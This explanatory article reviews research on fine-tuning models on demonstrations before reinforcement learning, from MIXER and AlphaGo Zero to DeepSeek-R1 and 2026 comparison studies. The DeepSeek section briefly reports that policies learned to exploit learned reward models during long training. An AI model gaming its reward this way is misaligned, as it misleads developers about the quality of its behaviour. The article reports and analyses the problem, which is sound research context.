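Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the attempts at each problem with one another. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

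Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With one success in 16 attempts, the correct answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 attempts right 44% of the time. A starting model that is already very good at the training problems therefore also wastes many of its attempts, and the developer has to find harder problems.

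### Teaching the format a reward program needs

A good answer can also receive no reward because the scoring software cannot find it. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used SFT mainly to prevent this when training Qwen3-14B-Base to answer questions about symptoms such as chest pain. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another, so that software could separate the two before scoring. The base model did not do this reliably.

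The researchers split their heart-related questions in half, using one half for SFT and the other for reinforcement learning. For the SFT half, they combined each reference answer with reasoning written by MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, and placed both inside the correct tags. After this training, the model produced the format consistently enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

In the second stage, the model wrote six answers to each question. A larger model checked each answer against a rubric of criteria, such as whether it advised calling emergency services, and software combined the results into a reward. The researchers left out questions with fewer than four criteria, since the six answers would often get the same score. They also designed the reward to give partial credit, so that an answer meeting 17 of 18 criteria would score well above one meeting 10.

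On 500 heart-related conversations from HealthBench, accuracy rose from 36.2% for the base model to 50.2% after both stages. Accuracy reached only 39.6% and 41.2% with two simpler ways of combining the criteria, so the reward design mattered a great deal. Ahmadi and colleagues did not report a score after SFT alone, so some of the improvement over the base model could come from the demonstrations.

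### Where the warm start came from

Researchers started reinforcement learning from models trained by imitation years before chat assistants existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues wanted to train small networks to translate, write headlines and caption images. Reinforcement learning would let the model practise continuing its own text, with the finished sentence's BLEU or ROUGE score as the reward.

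They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples a sentence and makes its words more likely if the reward is higher than expected and less likely if lower. When they started from a network with random weights, training did not converge in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

Imitation training narrowed the range of words that reinforcement learning had to search. The researchers describe this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. It was about 10,000 for a random network and about 50 for a good one trained on example text. Choosing among 50 words at each step still allows about 10¹⁷ ten-word sentences, but a model that chooses among plausible words will often get part of a sentence right, and BLEU and ROUGE give credit for partial matches.

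Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, first trained the network by imitation alone. It then kept imitation for most of each sentence but used REINFORCE for the last two or three words, and moved the switching point earlier in steps until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence. Compared with imitation alone, this raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 BLEU and the headline score from 13.0 to 16.2 ROUGE. Mixing the two losses from the start, without the gradual schedule, was not enough for a randomly initialized network to start learning.

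These networks had no pretraining on general text, so they had to learn both the language and the task by imitation. A modern base model has already learned the language. The case for a separate SFT stage is therefore weaker than it was in 2015, and some developers now omit it.

### Nearly right translations

A good starting model does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find better answers. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the correct token starts out unlikely. They simulated the choice of a single token, taking the starting probabilities from a real translation system with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens near the top of the initial ranking earned 1, and the rest earned 0.

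If the correct token started in second place, REINFORCE made it the most likely one within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, it did not reach first place in that time. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The policy kept sampling tokens that were already likely, and the points it received for them made them more likely still.

In the real system, when the correct token was not already ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73. Choshen and colleagues then repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about quality, and the score rose to 30.72. They suspect that much of the gain came from the model becoming more confident in its existing choices.

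*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found a clearer role for the reward when it used reinforcement learning to adapt a model trained on one collection of texts to another. Different versions of the method raised the score from 20.35 to between 21.6 and 24.5, while a constant reward left it unchanged. The starting model was worse suited to the new texts, so it probably made more mistakes that a better choice among its likely words could fix. Neither study suggests that reinforcement learning can easily raise the probability of a translation the model would almost never write.

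### Coverage

Recent theory uses the term coverage for how much probability a model gives to good responses. Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and for choosing the best of many samples. A model's average next-token loss can be a poor guide to coverage, because a model can predict most tokens well and still rarely write a good complete response. Their analysis suggests that next-token training still improves coverage, and faster than it improves the loss on new text. The theory mainly concerns pretraining, but SFT uses the same loss.

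Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by how many samples it takes to see a best response:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses | x)

A lower C is better. Suppose a model gives a best response 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the other half. C is then (10 + 1,000)/2, or 505, because the hard prompts need about 1,000 attempts each. The average success rate, about 5%, might suggest that 20 samples are enough. Demonstrations for the hard prompts would therefore improve coverage far more than additional ones for the easy prompts.

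Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. A model might give an excellent answer 2% of the time, a decent one 70% of the time, and a bad one 28% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.8, and 0. The average reward is 0.58, so the excellent and decent answers both score above average. But the decent answer comes up 35 times as often, so training reinforces it much more. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the first REINFORCE update makes the excellent answer less likely, even though the average reward rises.

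Huang and colleagues prove that this effect, which they call coverage collapse, can be severe. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find a best response. REINFORCE first makes that response extremely rare while the reward rises, and then needs an enormous number of steps to recover it. This happens even when the exact effect of every update is known, so more samples would not help. The construction does not show how often this happens in language models.

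A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, but a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become very rare. Huang and colleagues instead recommend a strong penalty with a reference that changes. After the policy improves a little, the developer makes it the new reference and continues training.

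The earlier calculation shows why this can work. With β = 0.2, one round of training raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 0.015%. If the resulting policy becomes the reference, a second round raises it to about 2%, and a third to about 77%. These figures assume that each round reaches the optimum, which is unrealistic while the answer is too rare to sample, so resets do not replace a good starting model. The researchers prove that their method works for simplified models with fixed internal features. They note that DeepSeek already resets the reference in its training, and that the method behind Moonshot's Kimi models has a similar effect.

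### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much coverage matters by using SFT to change it. The task was to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They trained one copy of a model on data that was one-fifth examples of this quotation, and another copy to avoid it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the complete quotation.

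The copies that had practised the quotation quickly learned to produce it every time. The copies trained to avoid it never produced it, so they received no reward and learned nothing. Among models without either kind of SFT, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, showed no visible progress for 40 steps and then began to improve. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed to learn it. Those two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison between copies of the same model is better evidence. The researchers saw a similar pattern with a competition mathematics problem.

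The failures depended on the all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit, with more for outputs that needed fewer edits to match the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach the quotation even to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first. For the mathematics problem, they had a language model give credit for any of five steps in the correct solution. But both rewards required knowing the answer in advance, and a developer who has a full solution can also use it as a demonstration.

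## Reinforcement learning without demonstrations first

Some developers have skipped SFT or found a cheaper source of demonstrations, and a few researchers have compared the same model trained with and without SFT.

### Summaries that copy the original

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried RLHF with and without SFT on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used no demonstrations when training the model to continue book passages in a cheerful or descriptive style. The base model could already continue text, and 5,000 human choices between sample continuations were enough to change its style. Contractors preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

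For summaries, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" started RLHF from the base model and, separately, from the same model after SFT on existing summaries. It used 60,000 human judgments for each dataset. Fixed rules did part of what SFT normally does. The prompt ended with "TL;DR:", and a summary without a line break in the right place got a score of −1, so RLHF could teach even the base model where to stop.

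| | RLHF from the base model | SFT, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Copied whole sentences, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Copied whole sentences, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferred by contractors, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred by contractors, news | 74% | 26% |
| Average ROUGE score, Reddit | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Average ROUGE score, news | 28.7 | 31.6 |

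Without SFT, the model mostly copied sentences from the post or article, which made it accurate because a copied sentence usually stays true. The model with SFT wrote more of its own sentences but often swapped names or combined facts wrongly. Unsurprisingly, it scored higher on ROUGE, which measures similarity to the kind of summary it was trained to imitate.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the copying. They had told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the base model was accurate when it copied, so training reinforced copying. Contractors may also have favoured copied sentences because they are quick to check. This second explanation would account for why contractors, surprisingly, preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They preferred the first three sentences of the post or article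 to the model's summary in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

The contractors' preference is therefore poor evidence that skipping SFT produces better summaries. The comparison does show that the starting model can have a lasting influence on what reinforcement learning produces, since with the same amount of feedback one model learned to copy and the other mostly did not.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Before RLHF, the two models began summaries by copying the first three words of the text about equally often (1.3% and 1.5% on Reddit, 10.4% and 9.4% on news). On news, SFT had raised the number of accurate summaries from 6 of 30 to 19, so copying offered the fine-tuned model less of an advantage. On Reddit, SFT had raised the number only from 6 to 8, too little to explain much of the difference.

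### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the reward doesn't depend on a contractor's habits. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still began with imitation. DeepMind trained a network to predict human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people.

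In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero only on games against itself, starting with a network that played at random. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

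AlphaGo Zero still used some imitation. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured. The network played better with the search than without it, so it was learning from demonstrations by a stronger version of itself.

Go suits this approach much better than language does. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful reward, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half. A player has at most 361 points to place a stone, while a Llama model chooses among 32,000 tokens at each step. Like Ranzato and colleagues' networks, a language model with random weights would make little progress by reinforcement learning alone. It needs pretraining on human text first, so it learns a great deal from people even without demonstrations.

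### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek named its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero after this precedent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model with reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work.

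R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each problem, and GRPO compared them. Software checked final answers in mathematics and ran programs against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek used no reward models for these problems because it had found that policies learned to exploit them during long training. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, so R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses.

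Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the score reached 86.7%. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back to check its work or try another method, often after writing "wait".

The starting score helps explain why this worked without SFT. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts would include a correct one 93% of the time. Real problems differ in difficulty, but from the beginning the model must have made both right and wrong attempts on many of them.

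The base model had also been trained on more worked reasoning than the word "Zero" suggests. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately. The prompt also helped by presenting each problem as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant and describing the required layout. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of dialogue template made DeepSeek-V3-Base more likely to answer at all.

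However, R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, its reasoning was hard to read, and it gave only the final answer after the reasoning, with no explanation. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because its training had covered problems with checkable answers. The rewards had not penalised any of these faults.

### What the cold start repaired

To make DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of demonstrations before reinforcement learning, a step called a cold start. Most of the reasoning in the demonstrations came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, then tidied them and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational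 style, a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

The demonstrations used the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says that it reflects the company's design choices and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

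After the cold start came reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then more SFT on about 800,000 examples, and finally reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. These are some of the scores along the way, in per cent:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After cold start and first RL stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
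| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The cold start produced most of the improvement in following explicit instructions, and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then barely changed this ability. The cold start also raised the base model's AIME score most of the way to R1-Zero's, but only because R1-Zero had already found the solutions used in the demonstrations. The biggest improvement in chat came from the last stage of reinforcement learning, which used reward models for general requests.

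The first and third columns of scores give the closest comparison between training with and without SFT. R1-Zero did better on both mathematics tests and on science, while the model with a cold start did better on programming and following instructions. But their training also differed in other ways. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length late in training, which produced a jump in performance, but did not do this in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. It also rewarded R1 for writing its reasoning in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

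That extra reward makes it hard to tell how much the cold start reduced language mixing. DeepSeek evidently did not expect demonstrations to be enough, and it still often saw mixed-language reasoning during reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

Sources also differ on why DeepSeek added the cold start. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper that cites readability and better performance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says the cold start was meant to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. In the revised paper, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". The scores fit this last explanation best, since R1-Zero had trained successfully without a cold start and was ahead in mathematics at the comparable stage.

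For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek still had people create supervised data and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It does not recommend dropping demonstrations for every task.

### Anthropic's substitutes for human demonstrations

Several years earlier, Anthropic had found ways to avoid collecting large sets of human demonstrations. Its first substitute was the prompt of 14 conversations that Askell and colleagues put in front of every request. They trained a copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the same next-token probabilities that the original gave with it. This method, known as context distillation or prompt distillation, doesn't require anyone to write a response to each request.

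Anthropic then used a model trained this way as the starting point for RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes this initial training as closer to simple prompting than to SFT on demonstrations. It taught the model the format of a conversation and roughly how an assistant behaves, and the model learned the rest from human comparisons.

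The second substitute was the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a method for making a model harmless without human labels for harmful responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. They created the demonstrations in four steps.

1. The assistant responded to a harmful request, for example by explaining how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
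2. A further prompt asked it to criticise its response according to a written principle, such as avoiding illegal or unethical advice.
3. It rewrote the response to deal with the criticism. The researchers repeated the criticism and revision several times, choosing a principle at random each time.
4. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised responses, together with ordinary helpful ones.

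In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses, and another model chose the more harmless one in each pair. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the reward. Bai and colleagues explain that they fine-tuned first to change which responses the model tends to give, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and training.

Suppose a model responds harmlessly to a certain kind of request once in 1,000 attempts. Only about one in 500 pairs of its responses will contain one harmless and one harmful response. If SFT raises the rate to one half, half of the pairs will, so the choices will contain far more information about the difference between harmless and harmful responses.

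Both methods still relied on people, who wrote the 14 conversations, the principles and many of the requests, and whose preferences were used to train the helpful assistant that produced the revisions. But a developer who wants to change the model's behavior can edit a principle and regenerate the demonstrations, which is much cheaper than having contractors rewrite them.

### Comparisons in narrow fields

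Several papers from 2026 compare reinforcement learning with and without SFT for a particular task. Most of these comparisons start from a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, so "without SFT" means without SFT on that task.

In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a written planning problem into equations and a program that finds the best solution. The models could run code and correct their mistakes before giving a final answer. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B solved an average of 70.4% of problems across eight benchmarks when trained with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 69.6% when SFT came first.

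SFT's apparent benefit on one benchmark of complex problems may be ordinary variation between training runs. The model scored 76.6% with SFT and 64.0% without it, but another instruction-tuned model of the same kind, which Lu and colleagues trained for their main results without SFT on the task, scored 76.1%.

But when Lu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model had trouble keeping to the required output format, and its reward began to fall after about 60 steps, even though the reward included small bonuses for the right format. They conclude that a base model needs SFT first, but they do not report a run that adds SFT to this base model. Chu and colleagues' base model failed in a similar way.

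R1-Zero also started from a base model, so reinforcement learning on a base model does not always fail. DeepSeek's base model was far larger than Lu and colleagues', and its output format was simple, with reasoning in one place and an answer in another. Lu and colleagues' model had to write code in one kind of tag, read the results in another, and finish with a program in a third.

An instruction-tuned model can also struggle if the format and tools are new to it. *IndusAgent* (2026) describes a system that looks for defects in photographs of manufactured products. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that accepts images. It can use six tools, for example to crop the picture or measure a distance. It always gives a preliminary diagnosis, receives the results of any tools it chose, and then gives a final diagnosis. If it finds a defect, it must also give the location and choose a name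 from a fixed list. The SFT data consisted of 3,000 inspections by a teacher model that had used the same tools.

| Training | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 68.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 85.3% |

The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and normal products, so guessing would score 50%. Each stage alone helped only a little, but together they raised the score by 24 points. One likely reason is that most of the reward depended on the final diagnosis, so a model that could barely use the tools would seldom learn that using them well improved its diagnoses. The researchers caution that their result does not show SFT is necessary for inspection in general.

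The task can affect the results even when the model and training method stay the same. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to classify memes and explain its choice. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 combines the share of the model's labels for a category that are correct with the share of that category's memes that the model finds.

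When classifying English memes as hateful or not, the model scored 0.75 without SFT and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. When classifying Arabic memes into four categories, it scored 0.56 to 0.60 with SFT and 0.33 without it, which Kmainasi and colleagues describe as a collapse.

Accuracy on the Arabic memes hardly differed, though, at 70.9% without SFT and 72.4% to 72.9% with it. About two thirds of the test memes were "not propaganda", while "not-meme" and "other" made up only 5% each. A model can therefore be fairly accurate while nearly ignoring the small categories, but its macro-F1 will be low. The model trained without SFT had probably learned little about these categories. It had not collapsed, however, since it did better than the untrained model, which scored 63.1% for accuracy and 0.28 for macro-F1 when asked to reason first.

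SFT could help with this problem. The definition of "other" is a convention of the dataset, and a demonstration gives the model the right label even if the model would never have chosen it. The fine-tuned models also learned from explanations and, in some versions, from labels for specific propaganda techniques and from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, so the comparison reflects this extra information as well as the order of training. Each result also comes from a single training run.

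A developer can check for these problems before deciding whether to collect demonstrations. Sampling a few hundred responses from the starting model shows how often software can read them, how often they earn a reward, and whether every tool and category the task needs appears at least occasionally.

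## When more fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning worse

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the best test score can lead to a worse final model. A developer has to decide how long to continue SFT and which of the resulting models to use for reinforcement learning, and the one with the best score is the obvious choice. Large companies often assign the two stages to separate teams, so the SFT team has a strong reason to choose by test score.

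### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They began with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B and with the base version of Qwen3 4B. They fine-tuned copies of each on mathematics solutions written by reasoning models, varying the number of examples, how they chose them and the number of epochs. They then trained the copies with RLVR, using GRPO, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

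In the Llama experiments, models that scored higher after SFT usually also scored higher after reinforcement learning, but the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

Repetition was one cause of the mismatch. Mistral NeMo scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two, but the eight-epoch version was visibly worse after reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped in most of the experiments. Two passes through half of a dataset usually gave better results than one pass through all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

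Gains during SFT were also misleading when the examples were short. With the same SFT budget, Llama 3 improved faster when trained on the shortest solutions in the dataset than on a random selection, but scored significantly lower after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions resemble what the model would have written anyway. They are easy to learn, but they seem to teach less of the reasoning that reinforcement learning can build on.

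Every kind of SFT greatly raised Qwen3's score before reinforcement learning, but several kinds made its final score lower than that of a copy with no SFT. Two selections of examples improved the final score: the longest examples, and a mix of 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. The mix gave the best Qwen3 model in the study.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report a more severe case in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 difficult mathematics questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 24.6% on four benchmarks before training and 24.5% after RLVR alone. SFT on the solutions instead lowered the average to 16.3%, and RLVR after that raised it only to 17.4%. A developer would have noticed this damage before starting reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 cases are harder to catch because the fine-tuned models looked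 much better than the base model.

### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements taken after SFT that could predict the final score. One was pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 problems every time and never solves the rest, while model B solves 80 of them half of the time and never solves the other 20. Model A has the better average accuracy, 50% against 40%. But its attempts at any one problem are all right or all wrong, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Model B has a pass@64 of almost 80%, and reinforcement learning can bring its accuracy closer to that figure by making its successful attempts more common.

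The researchers estimated pass@64 from 256 attempts at each problem. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A problem with only 4 correct answers in 256 attempts adds 1.6% to average accuracy but 69% to pass@64. The measure therefore gives a lot of weight to problems that the model can solve only occasionally, which are the ones with the most room for improvement.

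The other predictor was the loss on held-out demonstrations. This loss eventually rose steeply as the number of epochs increased, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning, probably because their responses had become too fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues had also seen the loss rise, but it had not hurt their models' scores after SFT.

The following rank correlations compare the predicted order of the models with their actual order after reinforcement learning. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

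| What varied in SFT | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs, Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs, Mistral NeMo | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples, Llama 3 | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Selection of examples, Mistral NeMo | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss cannot rank models trained on different selections of demonstrations, because each selection would need its own held-out examples and some texts are easier to predict than others. Pass@64 does not have this problem, but measuring it takes a lot of compute when each answer runs to thousands of tokens.

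Although the study trained hundreds of models, each of these comparisons covers only 10 to 17 fine-tuned ones, so small differences between the two predictors mean little. The table also leaves out Qwen3, which the researchers excluded from the main analysis because its final scores were too close together.

### How repeated imitation reduces variety

The usual explanation for the damage is a loss of entropy. If a dataset has one demonstration per prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to that demonstration. Each further epoch therefore takes probability away from other responses, including good ones.

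Suppose that a model can approach a problem in four ways, which it uses with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Only the last works on this problem. The model has an 81% chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts. But the demonstrations of similar problems all use the first approach, and after several epochs of fine-tuning the model uses that one 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. The entropy of its choice, −Σ p log p, has fallen from 1.28 to 0.17.

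The 16 attempts now look much alike, and the chance that at least one uses the working approach is only 15%. If none does, they all get the same reward, so reinforcement learning has no difference to learn from. The model's test score may still have risen, since the first approach works on most other problems.

*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy and accuracy at both stages. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on DeepSeek-R1's answers to about 46,000 mathematics problems, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. They compared ordinary SFT with several modified versions, including their own, CurioSFT. Among the others, DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, PSFT limits how far the policy can move, and GEM discourages overconfident predictions. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

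| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT kept more entropy than ordinary SFT, and its lead grew from 2.5 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 points after it. This fits the explanation, but other results fit it less well. PSFT had almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT and still finished 3.1 points ahead of it, while GEM had by far the highest entropy and finished behind PSFT.

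Wang, Gu and colleagues describe a rapid collapse of entropy during SFT. But in the table, the base model had the lowest entropy, about half that of the model after ordinary SFT. SFT may have raised entropy at first, as the model learned DeepSeek-R1's pattern of stopping to reconsider, and later training may then have lowered it. SFT did not make reinforcement learning worse here, since even ordinary SFT led to a final score 6.4 points higher than reinforcement learning alone.

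Average entropy is also a crude measure because it does not show which tokens the model is uncertain about. A model that is unsure whether to write "wait" or "therefore" can explore different lines of reasoning, but uncertainty about a number stated in the problem only leads to mistakes. When the researchers added a term to the SFT loss that rewarded entropy on every token, entropy rose to 0.36 but accuracy after SFT slipped to 48.1%. Pass@k is a more relevant measure because it counts only variety that produces correct answers.

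### Lighter fine-tuning and earlier checkpoints

Meta limited SFT in Llama 4 for a similar reason. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), SFT and direct preference optimisation can "over-constrain the model", which restricts exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta used other Llama models to identify easy demonstrations and removed more than half of its SFT data. For the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, it removed 95%. After this light SFT, Meta used reinforcement learning and then a light round of direct preference optimisation.

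Meta's removal of easy examples is consistent with what Kang and colleagues later found about short ones. But Meta published no comparison with heavier SFT, and it also changed the reinforcement learning at the same time, selecting harder prompts and repeatedly filtering out those that had become easy. The announcement therefore shows what Meta believed and did, but not how much the lighter SFT helped.

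A developer can also save copies of the model during SFT, called checkpoints, and start reinforcement learning from an earlier one. *SignalReasoner* (Guozheng Sun, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Base, using graduate-level problems in wireless signal processing. During one epoch of SFT on 3,542 examples, the held-out loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684, then rose slightly to 0.71. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than reinforcement learning from an earlier one, even though the model had seen each SFT example only once.

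Sun attributes the difference to lower entropy in the final checkpoint, but reports no entropy measurements and no score for the run that started from that checkpoint. The benefit of the earlier checkpoint also depended on the algorithm. GRPO reached a final accuracy of 34.4% with SFT and 34.5% without it. GMPO, a variant that reduces the influence of individual tokens with extreme updates, reached 39.1% with SFT and 34.6% without it.

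Stopping fine-tuning too soon can also cause problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions to problems it could not solve. After many epochs, the model had memorised the solutions and explored little during reinforcement learning. When they stopped early to avoid this, the model had high entropy but could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the solutions. Neither version was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. High entropy can therefore mean only that a model has half-learned a new way of writing.

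Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. The extra work is mostly sampling answers, which takes little time compared with the up to five days that a single reinforcement learning run took in their experiments.

### Changing the fine-tuning loss

CurioSFT changes what the model learns from each demonstration. Alongside the ordinary SFT loss, it trains the model to stay close to a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model itself with its probabilities flattened:

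p_teacher(token) ∝ p_copy(token)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ is between 1.1 and 1.5. At 1.5, two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% become about 81% and 19%. The options stay in the same order, so the model keeps its plausible alternatives without giving much probability to nonsense.

The method chooses τ separately for each token, so that the teacher's entropy exceeds the copy's by roughly

0.5 / (1 + exp(−2 × (H − 1.2)))

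where H is the copy's entropy at that point. If H is 0.1, as it might be in the middle of a number, the target increase is only 0.05. If H is 2.2, as it might be at the start of a new line of reasoning, the increase is 0.44. With a fixed temperature instead, the fine-tuned model's average score on three tests outside mathematics training fell from 54.2% to 52.2%.

Each training step took about 25% longer than in ordinary SFT. The advantage after reinforcement learning was also smaller for the other models Wang, Gu and colleagues tried, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

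*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to demonstrated tokens that were unlikely under the starting model, to protect what the model already knows. DFT does something similar, but it uses the probabilities of the model being trained, which creates a feedback loop. A token that is already likely gets a large weight, becomes more likely and then gets an even larger weight, while an unlikely token soon has almost no effect on training. PriFT calculates its weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, so they do not change during training.

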